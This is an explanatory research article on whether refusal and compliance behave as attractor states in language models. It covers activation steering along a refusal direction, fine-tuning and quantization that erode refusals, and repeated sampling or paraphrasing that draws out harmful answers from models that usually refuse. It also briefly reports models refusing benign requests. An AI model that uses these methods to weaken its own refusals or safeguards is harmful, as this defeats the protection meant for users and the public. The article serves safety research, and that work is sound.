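# Refusal and compliance as attractor states in language model generation

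## What are refusal, compliance and an attractor?

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants are language models trained to answer requests and to decline some of them, such as a request for help making a weapon. A response that declines is a refusal, and a response that supplies what the user asked for is compliance. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states that nearby states approach and then stay near. Some researchers have proposed that refusal and compliance are attractors of the process that generates the text. On this view, a response moves towards one of the two and tends to come back if something disturbs it on the way. This is a claim about how the model produces its responses, and it could be false even of a model that refuses very reliably.

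### How a model generates text

The unit of text is the token, usually a word or a fragment of one. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The text before the next token, prompt included, is the prefix. From the prefix the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

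The program then draws one token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the prefix and runs the model again. The number T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 2. The higher-scoring token is about 7 times as likely as the other at T = 1, about 55 times at T = 0.5, and less than 3 times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At any temperature above zero, the same request can get different responses on different runs. Because each sampled token joins the prefix, one unlikely token near the start can change everything after it.

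Between the prefix and the scores lie the layers. At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers in a mid-sized model, and the layers change it one after another:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f_l is what that layer adds. One part of f_l is attention, which brings in information from earlier positions (omitted from the formula for brevity). The other is a small network that works on each position separately. Researchers call h the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position an activation. The model computes next-token scores from the last position's activation after the final layer. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, says that models have between 6 and about 100 layers, and that each layer has its own weights, so the rule for updating h differs from layer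 to layer.

A model's state changes from layer to layer while it computes one token, and from token to token while it writes a response. In a long conversation, it also changes from turn to turn. In each case, the sequence of states is a trajectory.

Because layers work by addition, an experimenter can change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. This is called steering. In a simple case from *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) averaged the layer-16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, over English Wikipedia text and over Chinese Wikipedia text, then subtracted the English average from the Chinese one. When they added the difference to the activations of English text, the model's next token was Chinese 59% of the time over 10,000 test tokens and clearly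 not Chinese 17% of the time. The rest, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language. Tuning the length of the vector raised the Chinese share to 68% and cut the clearly non-Chinese share to 11%, but a vector that is too long spoils the text. The same subtraction, with harmful and harmless requests in place of the two languages, gives the refusal direction. Steering is useful for studying attractors because the experimenter knows the size and direction of the push.

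### Where refusals come from, and how researchers label them

A model trained only to predict text from books and the web does not reliably refuse harmful requests. To make refusals more likely, developers first train the model on example conversations in which the reply to a harmful request is a refusal. Then they sample several replies to each of many requests, have people or another model rate them, and train the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The same training also rewards useful answers to harmless requests, so it encourages both refusal and compliance. It adjusts token probabilities without adding an explicit rule or switch, so experiments are needed to determine whether it produces something that works like a switch.

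A person or a second model reads each response and labels it as refusal or compliance. Many researchers add a third label, partial, for responses that decline the specific request but offer general information, give a diluted answer, or open with an apology and then help anyway. If a grader has only two labels, the outcomes will look as if they fall into two groups whatever the model did.

### Attractors in one worked system

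A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and an update rule that says how the state changes. A standard example with two attractors has a single number x as its state. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, treats a family of such systems, and one member of it is enough here:

x' = x − x³

where x' is the rate at which x changes. The rule has a picture. Define the potential V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. Then x' is minus the slope of V, so the state slides downhill on the curve, without momentum, faster where the curve is steeper. The curve has two valleys with a hump between them.

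A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Setting x − x³ to zero gives three fixed points, −1, 0 and 1. The derivative of the rule, 1 − 3x², determines which are stable. At −1 and 1 it is negative (−2), so a small displacement shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every half unit of time. At 0 it is positive (+1), so a small displacement grows. The two stable points are the attractors of this system. Every positive starting value leads to 1 and every negative one to −1, and these two sets of starting values are the basins of attraction. The boundary between them, 0, is also called a separatrix. The valley floors lie at V = −1/4 and the top of the hump at V = 0, so the barrier between the basins has height 1/4.

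One push moves the state from rest at 1 to 0.2, and a slightly harder push moves it from 1 to −0.1. The equation's exact solution gives the two trajectories below.

| Time after the push | Pushed to 0.2 | Pushed to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.49 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.83 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.98 |

The first push moves the state four fifths of the way to the boundary, but the system undoes it completely. The second push moves the state across the boundary, and the rule then carries it farther from where it started. The size of a push does not by itself determine whether the state returns, since a push from 1 up to 5 is far larger than either of these and the state still comes back. The state also moves more slowly near the boundary. It takes about one unit of time to reach 0.5 from 0.2, but more than six from 0.001. A process that stops after a fixed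 time can therefore end between the two attractors if it started close enough to the boundary.

An attractor can be a cycle or a large set of states instead of a single point. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The texts settled into a cycle in which each version resembled the one two rounds before. An attractor for refusal would have to be a large set of states, because there are countless ways to word a refusal. The boundary between basins can also be complicated. When Farid simulated a related two-valley system under a weak periodic force, a smooth curve separated the basins. Under a stronger force, the basins interleaved in fractal bands, where a tiny change in the starting point could alter the result.

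Noise adds small random kicks to x, and eventually a long enough run of kicks in one direction carries it over the hump into the other valley. A state that lasts a long time but eventually gives way to random disturbances is metastable. The average time to cross grows as exp(ΔV/D), where ΔV is the barrier height and D the noise intensity, so it depends very steeply on the noise. For this double well, the full formula, which the physicist Hendrik Kramers published in 1940, gives an average wait of about 290 time units at D = 0.06 and about 18,500 at D = 0.03. Farid checked the law by simulating 400 particles at each of several noise levels and estimated a barrier height of 0.23, close to the true 0.25. In text generation, the noise comes from sampling. At a temperature of 0.55, GPT-2 fell into two repetition loops while continuing a single prompt, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens,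 and got out of both.

### The hypothesis and what it predicts

In 1982 John Hopfield described a neural network that stores memories as attractors, so that a damaged pattern settles into the nearest stored one. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak located the fixed points of trained recurrent networks and used the motion around them to explain how the networks solved their tasks. Unlike a stack of different layers, both kinds of network apply one rule repeatedly.

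People first applied the idea of an attractor to chat models informally. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), following a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, reported that a model with alignment training had four stock ways of describing the computer scientist Grace Hopper. When the text was disturbed, the model returned to one of them, even at temperature 1. The base model, which lacked that training, did not do this even at low temperatures. The result is suggestive, but it covers only one prompt and concerns style more than refusal.

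Finlayson and colleagues come closest to the hypothesis considered here. They propose that a model's layers move activations towards attracting basins and so correct disturbed ones, and they describe two basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for refusal and one for compliance. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes something similar for correct and hallucinated answers, with a basin for each and a narrow boundary between them. These two basins are far from equal. Disturbing a single step turned a correct trajectory into a hallucinated one in 87.5% of cases, while the reverse correction succeeded in at most 29.2% of cases in a sweep over steps at one layer. The double well in the example is therefore symmetric only for convenience, and the basins for refusal and compliance might be just as unequal.

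The hypothesis is that there are two sets of states, one of refusals and one of compliant responses, and that the model's own updates carry most trajectories into one or the other and undo any disturbance that does not cross the boundary. A model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests fits this description, but it also fits simpler ones. The most useful alternative is a plain threshold, in which a state x does not move by itself and the model refuses whenever x ends above zero. This alternative has two outcomes and a sharp boundary but no attractors. The attractor hypothesis makes four predictions beyond "the model usually refuses", and some distinguish it from a threshold better than others.

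Responses scored on a scale from full refusal to full compliance should cluster at the two ends, with few in the middle. This is the easiest prediction to satisfy for the wrong reason, because test sets often combine plainly harmful requests with plainly harmless ones, which would produce two groups of responses under almost any mechanism. Borderline requests and repeated samples of the same request are better tests.

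If refusal and compliance are attractors, the model's states after a push should draw closer to those of an undisturbed run, as the gap of 0.8 in the left-hand column of the table shrinks to 0.03 by time 3. An unchanged outcome is weaker evidence, because under the threshold rule a push that stops short of zero also leaves the outcome unchanged, even though the state stays displaced. Ten pushes of 0.2, one time unit apart, take the threshold state from 1 to −1, but they never take the double-well state below 0.75, because it recovers most of the displacement between pushes. Of the four predictions, this return after a push most clearly separates attractors from a threshold.

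If refusal and compliance are attractors, there should also be a narrow boundary between them where small changes flip the outcome, while changes of the same size elsewhere have no effect. A gradual response, in which each extra bit of pressure makes refusal a little less likely across the whole range, would count against this. A threshold also has a sharp boundary, so finding a sharp boundary does not show that anything pulls states away from it.

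Last, basin depth should predict robustness. Depth is roughly how much disturbance a state withstands before the outcome changes. In the worked system, it could be measured by either the distance from 1 to the boundary or the barrier height of 1/4. The prediction would be circular if the same kind of disturbance were used both to measure depth and to test robustness. If small pushes to the activations show that one refusal is in a deeper basin than another, the deeper one should also withstand other changes better, such as a rewording of the request or a change in the first few words of the reply.

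## What is the state, and what moves it?

A researcher has to choose a state and an update rule before testing whether refusal is an attractor. The state could be the activations, the prefix or the whole conversation, and a finding about one may not hold for another. The weights can also change, but only during training or when someone edits the model.

Farid calls layers, training steps and generated tokens the three "clocks" of a language model. They are nested because the model runs through all its layers to produce each token, and training sets the rule that layers and generation both follow. Farid lists what fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics correspond to on each clock, and marks each correspondence as proved, measured or conjectured. Basins of attraction are marked as measured across layers, based on evidence from simple classifier networks, and in training, where the step size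 and batch size affect which minimum the weights reach. For generation, basins are only conjectured, and the conjecture concerns prompts that lead into repetition loops. No entry in the list concerns refusal.

### Layers, tokens and turns

Within the layers, the state is the set of activations at all token positions, since attention links them, and the update is whatever the next layer adds. There is no randomness for a given prefix. The double well applies the same rule forever, but here the rule changes from layer to layer and stops after the last one. Layer 13 may move a state a long way even if layer 12 would leave it unchanged. "Approach and then stay near" also has no long-run meaning in a process this short, so Farid recommends finite-time versions of such ideas. For example, an experimenter can push the state at one layer and check whether the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed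 runs is smaller at the last layer than at the layer of the push.

In generation, the state is the prefix, and each update appends one sampled token. The weights are the same at every step, so the update rule is fixed, but the prefix never returns to an earlier state. Strictly speaking, then, it has no state to stay near. Only a summary of the prefix can recur, such as its last fifty tokens or whether it reads as a refusal. Farid makes this point about loops, and it also applies to refusal. A summary loses information, so two prefixes that end in the same sentence can still have different likely continuations because their earlier text differs.

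The prefix is the complete state only if nobody interferes with the activations. Programs keep a cache of results computed at earlier token positions, which the model could ordinarily recompute from the text. After steering, the cache can hold information that is not in the text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tested this with passages that a model had written without steering. The experimenters steered the model towards positive or negative feeling only while it filled the cache from those passages, and then gave it a choice. Stronger steering shifted the choice more, although the words were identical. Six other models showed corresponding effects. If an experimenter steers the first half of a response and then stops, the state is therefore the prefix plus the cache.

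In a conversation, the state is the transcript, and each update adds a user's message and the model's whole reply. Whether the conversation "returns to refusal" therefore depends partly on the user, who may keep pushing by rephrasing the request after every refusal or may drop the subject. Farid raises a similar issue for models that receive feedback from tools or an environment, where generation is no longer a closed system. A researcher can close the system by scripting or simulating the user, but the result may not hold for other users.

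### The refusal probability

Random sampling causes a further difficulty for tokens and turns. The same prefix can lead to refusal on one run and compliance on the next, so the usual definition of a basin does not sort prefixes into two groups.

For a prefix s, let q(s) be the probability that a response continued from s ends as a refusal, with the temperature and other sampling settings held fixed. Physicists and chemists use the same quantity, called the committor, to study molecules that switch between two forms. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a trajectory reaches one set of states before another. It equals 1 in the first set and 0 in the other, and the surface where it equals 1/2 replaces the basin boundary. In machine learning, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) shows that the value of a partial response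 equals the expected final reward over its continuations, which is q(s) if a refusal earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A researcher can estimate q(s) by sampling continuations and calculating the fraction that end as refusals. With 100 continuations and a true value near 0.9, the standard error is about 0.03.

The values of q before and after a token obey a simple equation. A response that has reached s continues with exactly one next token a, which has probability p(a|s). The prefix is then s+a, and the chance of a refusal from there is q(s+a). Multiplying the two and adding over all possible tokens gives

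q(s) = Σ_a p(a|s) q(s+a)

The tokens include the marker that ends the response, after which q is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The equation also assumes that responses end. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a method for verifying language models, states that the chance of a response being unfinished after n tokens must fall to zero as n grows. Any limit on response length ensures this.

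Suppose a model has only three possible first tokens, A, B and C:

| First token | Probability | q after it | Contribution to q | Change in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 | +0.085 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | −0.855 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | −0.405 |

The contributions add up to q = 0.905 before the first token. The changes in q, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero because a likely small rise balances two unlikely large falls. This makes q a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) states the general result that the probability of any event is a martingale in a process whose next step depends only on its current state.

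Because q is a martingale, it does not rise on average as the response goes on, however strongly refusal attracts. The value of q already takes the attraction into account, so near a strong refusal attractor it is close to 1 from the start. An experimenter who disturbs many responses and then tracks their average q will see a flat line, apart from sampling error, whether or not the model is correcting for the disturbance.

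### Why early commitment is not enough

For any yes-or-no label, q must be 0 or 1 once the response is complete. The squared changes in q over a response add up, on average, to the starting value of q(1 − q). In the example that total is 0.086, and the first token accounts for 0.068 of it, or 79%. A researcher could correctly report that the first token mostly decides the outcome, but a model that picks an opening at random and then continues consistently with it, with no tendency to correct a disturbance, would produce the same numbers. Even a label unrelated to refusal, such as whether the first word begins with a vowel, is settled almost at once.

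Arithmetic also partly explains why late reversals are rare. If q has reached 0.99, the chance that it ever falls to 0.5 or below is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%. This bound holds for every model and every label, so it cannot be evidence that refusal is an attractor.

Models also commit early on tasks where refusal isn't suspected to play a role. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens after which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 suddenly became confident of its final answer to common test questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At every token they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the continuation. This measure is narrower than q, which covers every possible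 continuation, but it serves a similar purpose. The preference settled on the eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, depending on the version of the task. From that point it was at 88% or more and did not flip again. It also settled early on eight answers that were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an unchanging outcome can be misleading under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the highest-scoring token. If a researcher restarts the model from the middle of a greedy response, it reproduces the rest of the same text because the decoding is deterministic. In terms of q, every greedy response is committed before its first token.

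Studying only the responses that ended as refusals creates a different problem. Among those, a token a follows s with probability p(a|s) q(s+a)/q(s) instead of p(a|s). In the example, token A opens 98.5% of the refusals but only 90% of all responses, and the average q after the first token is 0.98 instead of 0.905. Selection alone makes these responses look as if something drew them towards refusal. Similarly, in the continuous systems that Du and colleagues study, conditioning on an outcome adds a drift towards it.

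### How q changes with a disturbance

A one-off disturbance replaces the state s with another state s', and the model then runs undisturbed. (If the disturbance is to the activations, s' has to include the cache.) The rest of the response depends only on s', so the chance that the response still ends as a refusal is q(s'). If an experimenter forces token B in the example, that chance is 5%. One such value is not very informative about attractors. How q falls as the disturbance gets larger matters more.

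The double well shows what to look for. Let x = 1 stand for refusal and x = −1 for compliance, add noise of intensity 0.06, and end the run when x reaches either value. For comparison, take a random walk between the same two ends, with noise but no pull in either direction. Both systems always finish at 1 or −1, so both "commit", and q is a martingale in both. Their values of q after a push are nevertheless quite different:

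| State after the push | q in the double well | q in the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| −0.4 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

A push from 1 to 0.6 lowers the chance of refusal by 2 percentage points in the double well and by 20 in the random walk. In the double well, most of the drop happens between 0.4 and −0.4, around the boundary. In the random walk, the chance of refusal drops by the same amount for each equal increase in the push.

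Noise blurs this pattern. *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure* (Shi, Serdukova and colleagues, 2026) studied a model of Arctic plankton with a low-growth state and a bloom state. Noise turned the sharp boundary between them into a layer around q = 1/2, and the layer's width grew in proportion to the noise while the noise was weak. In the double well, halving the noise raises q at 0.2 from 0.78 to 0.87. A gradual curve from a language model sampled at a high temperature could therefore come from a blurred boundary, so it would not by itself rule out attractors.

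The shape of the curve also depends on how the researcher measures the disturbance. Stretching parts of the x scale and compressing others would turn the double-well column into a straight line. The researcher should therefore choose a scale, such as the length of the added vector or the number of replaced tokens, before looking at the outcomes. A curve that is flat and then steep is also consistent with a plain threshold, so the researcher must check separately whether the activations return after the disturbance.

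### Steering at every step changes the rule

Many steering experiments add the vector at every token for the whole response. This is a different kind of test, because the push becomes part of the update rule. In the double well without noise, it corresponds to

x' = x − x³ + c

With c = −0.3, the refusal attractor moves from 1 to 0.79 and the boundary moves from 0 to 0.34. A state at 0.2, which would have returned to refusal under the old rule, now goes to compliance. Once c is below about −0.385, the refusal attractor disappears and every starting state ends at compliance. A constant push measures how much force it takes to shrink or remove a basin, whereas a one-off push tests whether a state is inside it. That force is a reasonable measure of depth, but it should be kept separate from measures of recovery.

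For the same reason, q calculated for the unsteered model no longer gives the outcome probabilities while steering continues. Successful steering also does not show that compliance was an attractor beforehand. If a program drew tokens with the probabilities from the selection formula above, p(a|s)(1 − q(s+a))/(1 − q(s)), no response would end as a refusal, even for a request that the original model refuses 99.9% of the time. Real steering vectors are much cruder. When Zhang and colleagues steered their arithmetic model, its preference between "yes" and "no" shifted, but its written answers did not reliably flip.

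### Safety basins in weight space

The phrase "safety basin" usually refers to a model's weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four open chat models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, in small steps along a random direction scaled to the size of each layer's weights. At each step, they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse. Refusal stayed about as reliable as before within a region around the original weights, then collapsed almost at once beyond it. General capability declined more gradually. They proposed scoring how well a model's refusals would survive further training by averaging its safety margin over changes of up to half the size of the weights.

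The safety basin shows how many randomly changed versions of a model have similar refusal rates, which is useful to know before fine-tuning (further training on new data) or compressing the model. It is not a basin of attraction in the sense used for a response. A model's weights are fixed while it answers a request, and nothing moves them back after a random change. The changed model has a different update rule and therefore a different q. The safety basin does not show that a disturbed response returns to refusal.

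Later work found that the width of the region depends strongly on direction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B with random weight changes of a fixed small size and concluded, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions left its safety score unchanged. But a very short move in the worst direction they could find destroyed the model's abilities. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two directions in Llama 2 7B. They found that safety survived large moves along the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, but declined quickly along the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes. They describe moves perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous in general, which seems too broad, because with billions of weights nearly every random direction is close to perpendicular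 to it, and most random directions are harmless over short distances.

The flat floor of the basin partly reflects how researchers score the responses. Chen and colleagues saw basins mainly when they marked each response as a success or a failure, and smooth curves when they used the probabilities the model assigned to text. They argue that thresholds don't fully explain the basins, because inside the basin the model often worded its responses differently and still got the answer right.

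Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning on a harmless task can bend towards the few directions in weight space that matter for safety, even if it starts out perpendicular to them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in those directions grows at least as the square of training time early on, and the damage grows as the square of the distance, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16. The results in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) are more reassuring. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on a task changed the loss landscape for harmful content by 1.46%, compared with 20.37% for general text. The two findings may be compatible, since the weights can move far even if the loss landscape keeps its shape.

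The clearest evidence against a flat floor comes from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory, and 4-bit quantization leaves each weight only sixteen possible values. On adversarially worded requests, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 34.8%. Six random weight changes of the same size had an average effect close to zero, though individual ones moved the rate by as much as 7 points. Kaya then scaled the real rounding error up and down. The effect grew almost in proportion to the error, and half the error lowered compliance by 5.8 points. On a flat floor, half the error should have had almost no effect. Peng and colleagues used 80 plainly harmful requests, and the original models refused nearly all such requests, so their test was unlikely to detect a slope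 that appears on borderline requests.

Kaya also found that copies rounded to 8 bits, a much finer grid, produced harmful output at about the same rates as the originals when each model had to continue a reply that already began with compliance. Yet the label changed for between 3% and 10% of individual requests, in both directions. A basin estimated from average refusal rates can therefore appear unchanged even when many individual requests switch outcomes.

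## Does the same request always get the same decision?

The first prediction is that responses should cluster at refusal and compliance. The simplest way to test it is to send a model the same request many times and label every response.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, did this with 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, all plainly worded. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times: at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), with five random seeds at each. (A seed is the number that starts the random number generator.) Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial or compliance. Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's responses that received its most common label:

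SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

A request with 17 refusals, 2 partial answers and 1 compliant answer scores 17/20, or 0.85. A score of 1 means all 20 labels agree. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8.

Between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The table gives these flip rates for the five responses at temperature 0, the five at temperature 1, and all 20 together.

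| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

A single response labeled differently from the others counts as a flip, so the rate also rises with the number of responses. This is one reason the last column is the highest.

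Larsen examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The median index was 1.0, because 68% of requests got the same label all 20 times. Another 14% scored below 0.8. A single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time.

The unstable requests were concentrated in copyright. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, with a mean index of 0.57, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. These figures are rough, because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and does not state which model and judge the figures come from. Still, it makes sense that decisions vary most for copyright requests, where it is least clear whether the request is harmful.

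These results show one large group of requests that the models reliably refuse, but no second group that they reliably answer. The index alone cannot reveal a second group, because it gives the same score to a request that a model always refuses and one that it always answers. When Larsen plotted the index against the compliance rate, most requests clustered at stable refusal and the others were scattered across a variable region. Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable. These requests were all harmful, and the models refused between 79% and 93% of the time, so a second cluster might appear with other requests.

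### Partial answers and noisy labels

Averaged over the four models, the flip rate is 24.9% with three labels but 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, so more than half of the requests that flipped only moved between refusal and partial. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design requests to 19 models, five times each. Judges labelled 15.8% of the responses partial compliance and 29.1% direct refusals. Partial compliance is therefore common on requests like these, which counts somewhat against the first prediction.

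How many requests appear to get mixed decisions depends on the judge. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But most responses were refusals, so two judges labelling at random in the same proportions would agree 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. The judges agreed mostly about refusals. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labelled compliance, both gave that label to only 41%. Changing a single judge's instructions can also change the results substantially. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports harmful-response rates for DeepSeek V3 ranging from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve wordings of the judge's instructions.

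Larsen also recalculated the flip rate using only the responses on which both judges agreed, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may account for only part of that drop, because excluding disputed responses also removes those that really are borderline.

Decisions also flip at temperature 0, even though decoding is greedy there and all five responses to a request should be identical. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) traces such differences to the way servers process requests in batches. The make-up of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from that point. In that paper, refusal labels changed between runs in 1.0% to 4.3% of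 cases.

Some of Larsen's flips came only from the judge, Haiku. For nine of the 81 Qwen 2.5 requests that flipped at temperature 0, all five responses were identical, but Haiku gave them different labels. Nine is a minimum, because this check can't detect the judge's inconsistency when the responses differ.

### Two peaks without any basins

Even if better labels revealed two clear groups of requests, one with a refusal probability q close to 1 and the other with q close to 0, a simple threshold could still explain them. In this account, each request produces a signal, roughly how harmful it looks to the model. Sampling adds random noise, and the model refuses if the total exceeds a threshold. Psychologists call this signal detection theory, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to describe refusal in models that accept images.

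Let the signals follow a single bell curve centred on the threshold, and let the noise follow a bell curve too. The distribution of q across requests then depends only on how widely the signals vary compared with the noise:

| Spread of signals ÷ spread of noise | Requests with q below 0.05 or above 0.95 | Requests with q between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 74% | 4% |

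If the signals and the noise vary equally, every value of q is equally common. If the signals vary five times as much as the noise, q has two tall peaks with little between them, even though the requests differ smoothly and nothing pulls a response towards either outcome. A higher temperature adds noise and so moves more requests to intermediate values of q, as in Larsen's data. Added noise would do the same in a double well, so the effect of temperature does not favour either account.

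*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of a graded signal inside one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model each of several thousand questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity ten times, and grouped the questions by how often it refused. They then measured how closely its activations near the end of the prompt aligned with the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. Average alignment was lowest for questions the model never refused, higher for those it refused one to five times, and highest for those it refused more often. Even this last group averaged only 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 0.03 for harmless requests and 0.34 for a set of plainly harmful ones. These averages fit a graded signal, but they are weak evidence against two clusters. They would rise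 in the same order if every question belonged to one of two clusters and the mix changed from group to group.

### What 20 refusals in a row leave open

A model that refuses a request 20 times in a row could still comply with it up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. If it complies with probability r, the chance of 20 straight refusals is (1 − r)^20, which falls to 5% at r = 0.139. Larsen's 20 responses also combine four temperatures, with five responses at each, so the compliance rate at any one temperature could be much higher.

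| Refusals in a row | Highest compliance rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Pooling trials from different requests narrows the 95% interval, but the interval then describes the average across requests and is little evidence about any one of them. In Weidener and colleagues' study, seven models were each given 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, five times each. They refused in all 75 trials, which put the lower end of the interval at 95.1%.

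In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single greedy response to each, but over 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The 10,000-sample figure was 63.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

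Errors by the judge could produce numbers like these. If it misclassified one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer. But such errors probably don't fully explain the results, because the same judge found no harmful answers from Olmo for 82% of requests. That limits its error rate on Olmo's refusals to about 1 in 50,000, although the rate might be higher for a model with a different style.

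Two requests with a perfect stability index can therefore have compliance rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Rewording a request can change the rate by as much or more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times with no adversarial intent. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully went from about one in a million to 19%. A wide, smooth range of signals would explain such large differences, but basins with barriers of different heights would too, because the average time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height.

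### Larger models

Repeated sampling of commercial models also finds that most refusals are stable and a minority vary. In August 2026, Jordan took benign requests that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each refused once, and asked them four more times (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The share with mixed outcomes ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four repeats miss much of the variation, because a model that refuses a request 90% of the time will refuse it all four times in 66% of cases.

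Jordan warns against ranking the models by these numbers. The share for GPT-5.6 Sol could be from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how one counts the responses on which the two judges disagreed. That model also often repeated itself word for word in another part of the study, so its consistency may simply reflect less randomness in sampling.

In commercial systems, the model does not make every decision. In Jordan's first round, a separate filter stopped 794 requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790. The decision can also depend on how a user reaches the model. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim in all 15 runs on its website and in none through the programming interface. GPT-5.1 Chat refused the same request in 6 of 20 runs and in 3 of 20 on another occasion, with mixed outcomes even at temperature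 0.

Results can also become outdated within weeks. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked models 398 biology questions that they should refuse, ten times each, and later retested four of the models. The refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and by then nearly all of its refusals came from the provider's safeguards. An experiment on attractors needs fixed weights and no outside filter, which in practice means using an open model or having access from inside a company.

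### A better test

Comparing many requests mixes up differences between requests with what happens within a response. Sampling one borderline request, with a q of around one half, hundreds of times at a single temperature removes the differences between requests. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* took this approach with prompts that sometimes produce false answers. A judge with fixed settings and a finer scale than three labels could then show whether the responses cluster at the refusal and compliance ends of the scale. Even if they did, early commitment alone could explain the clustering.

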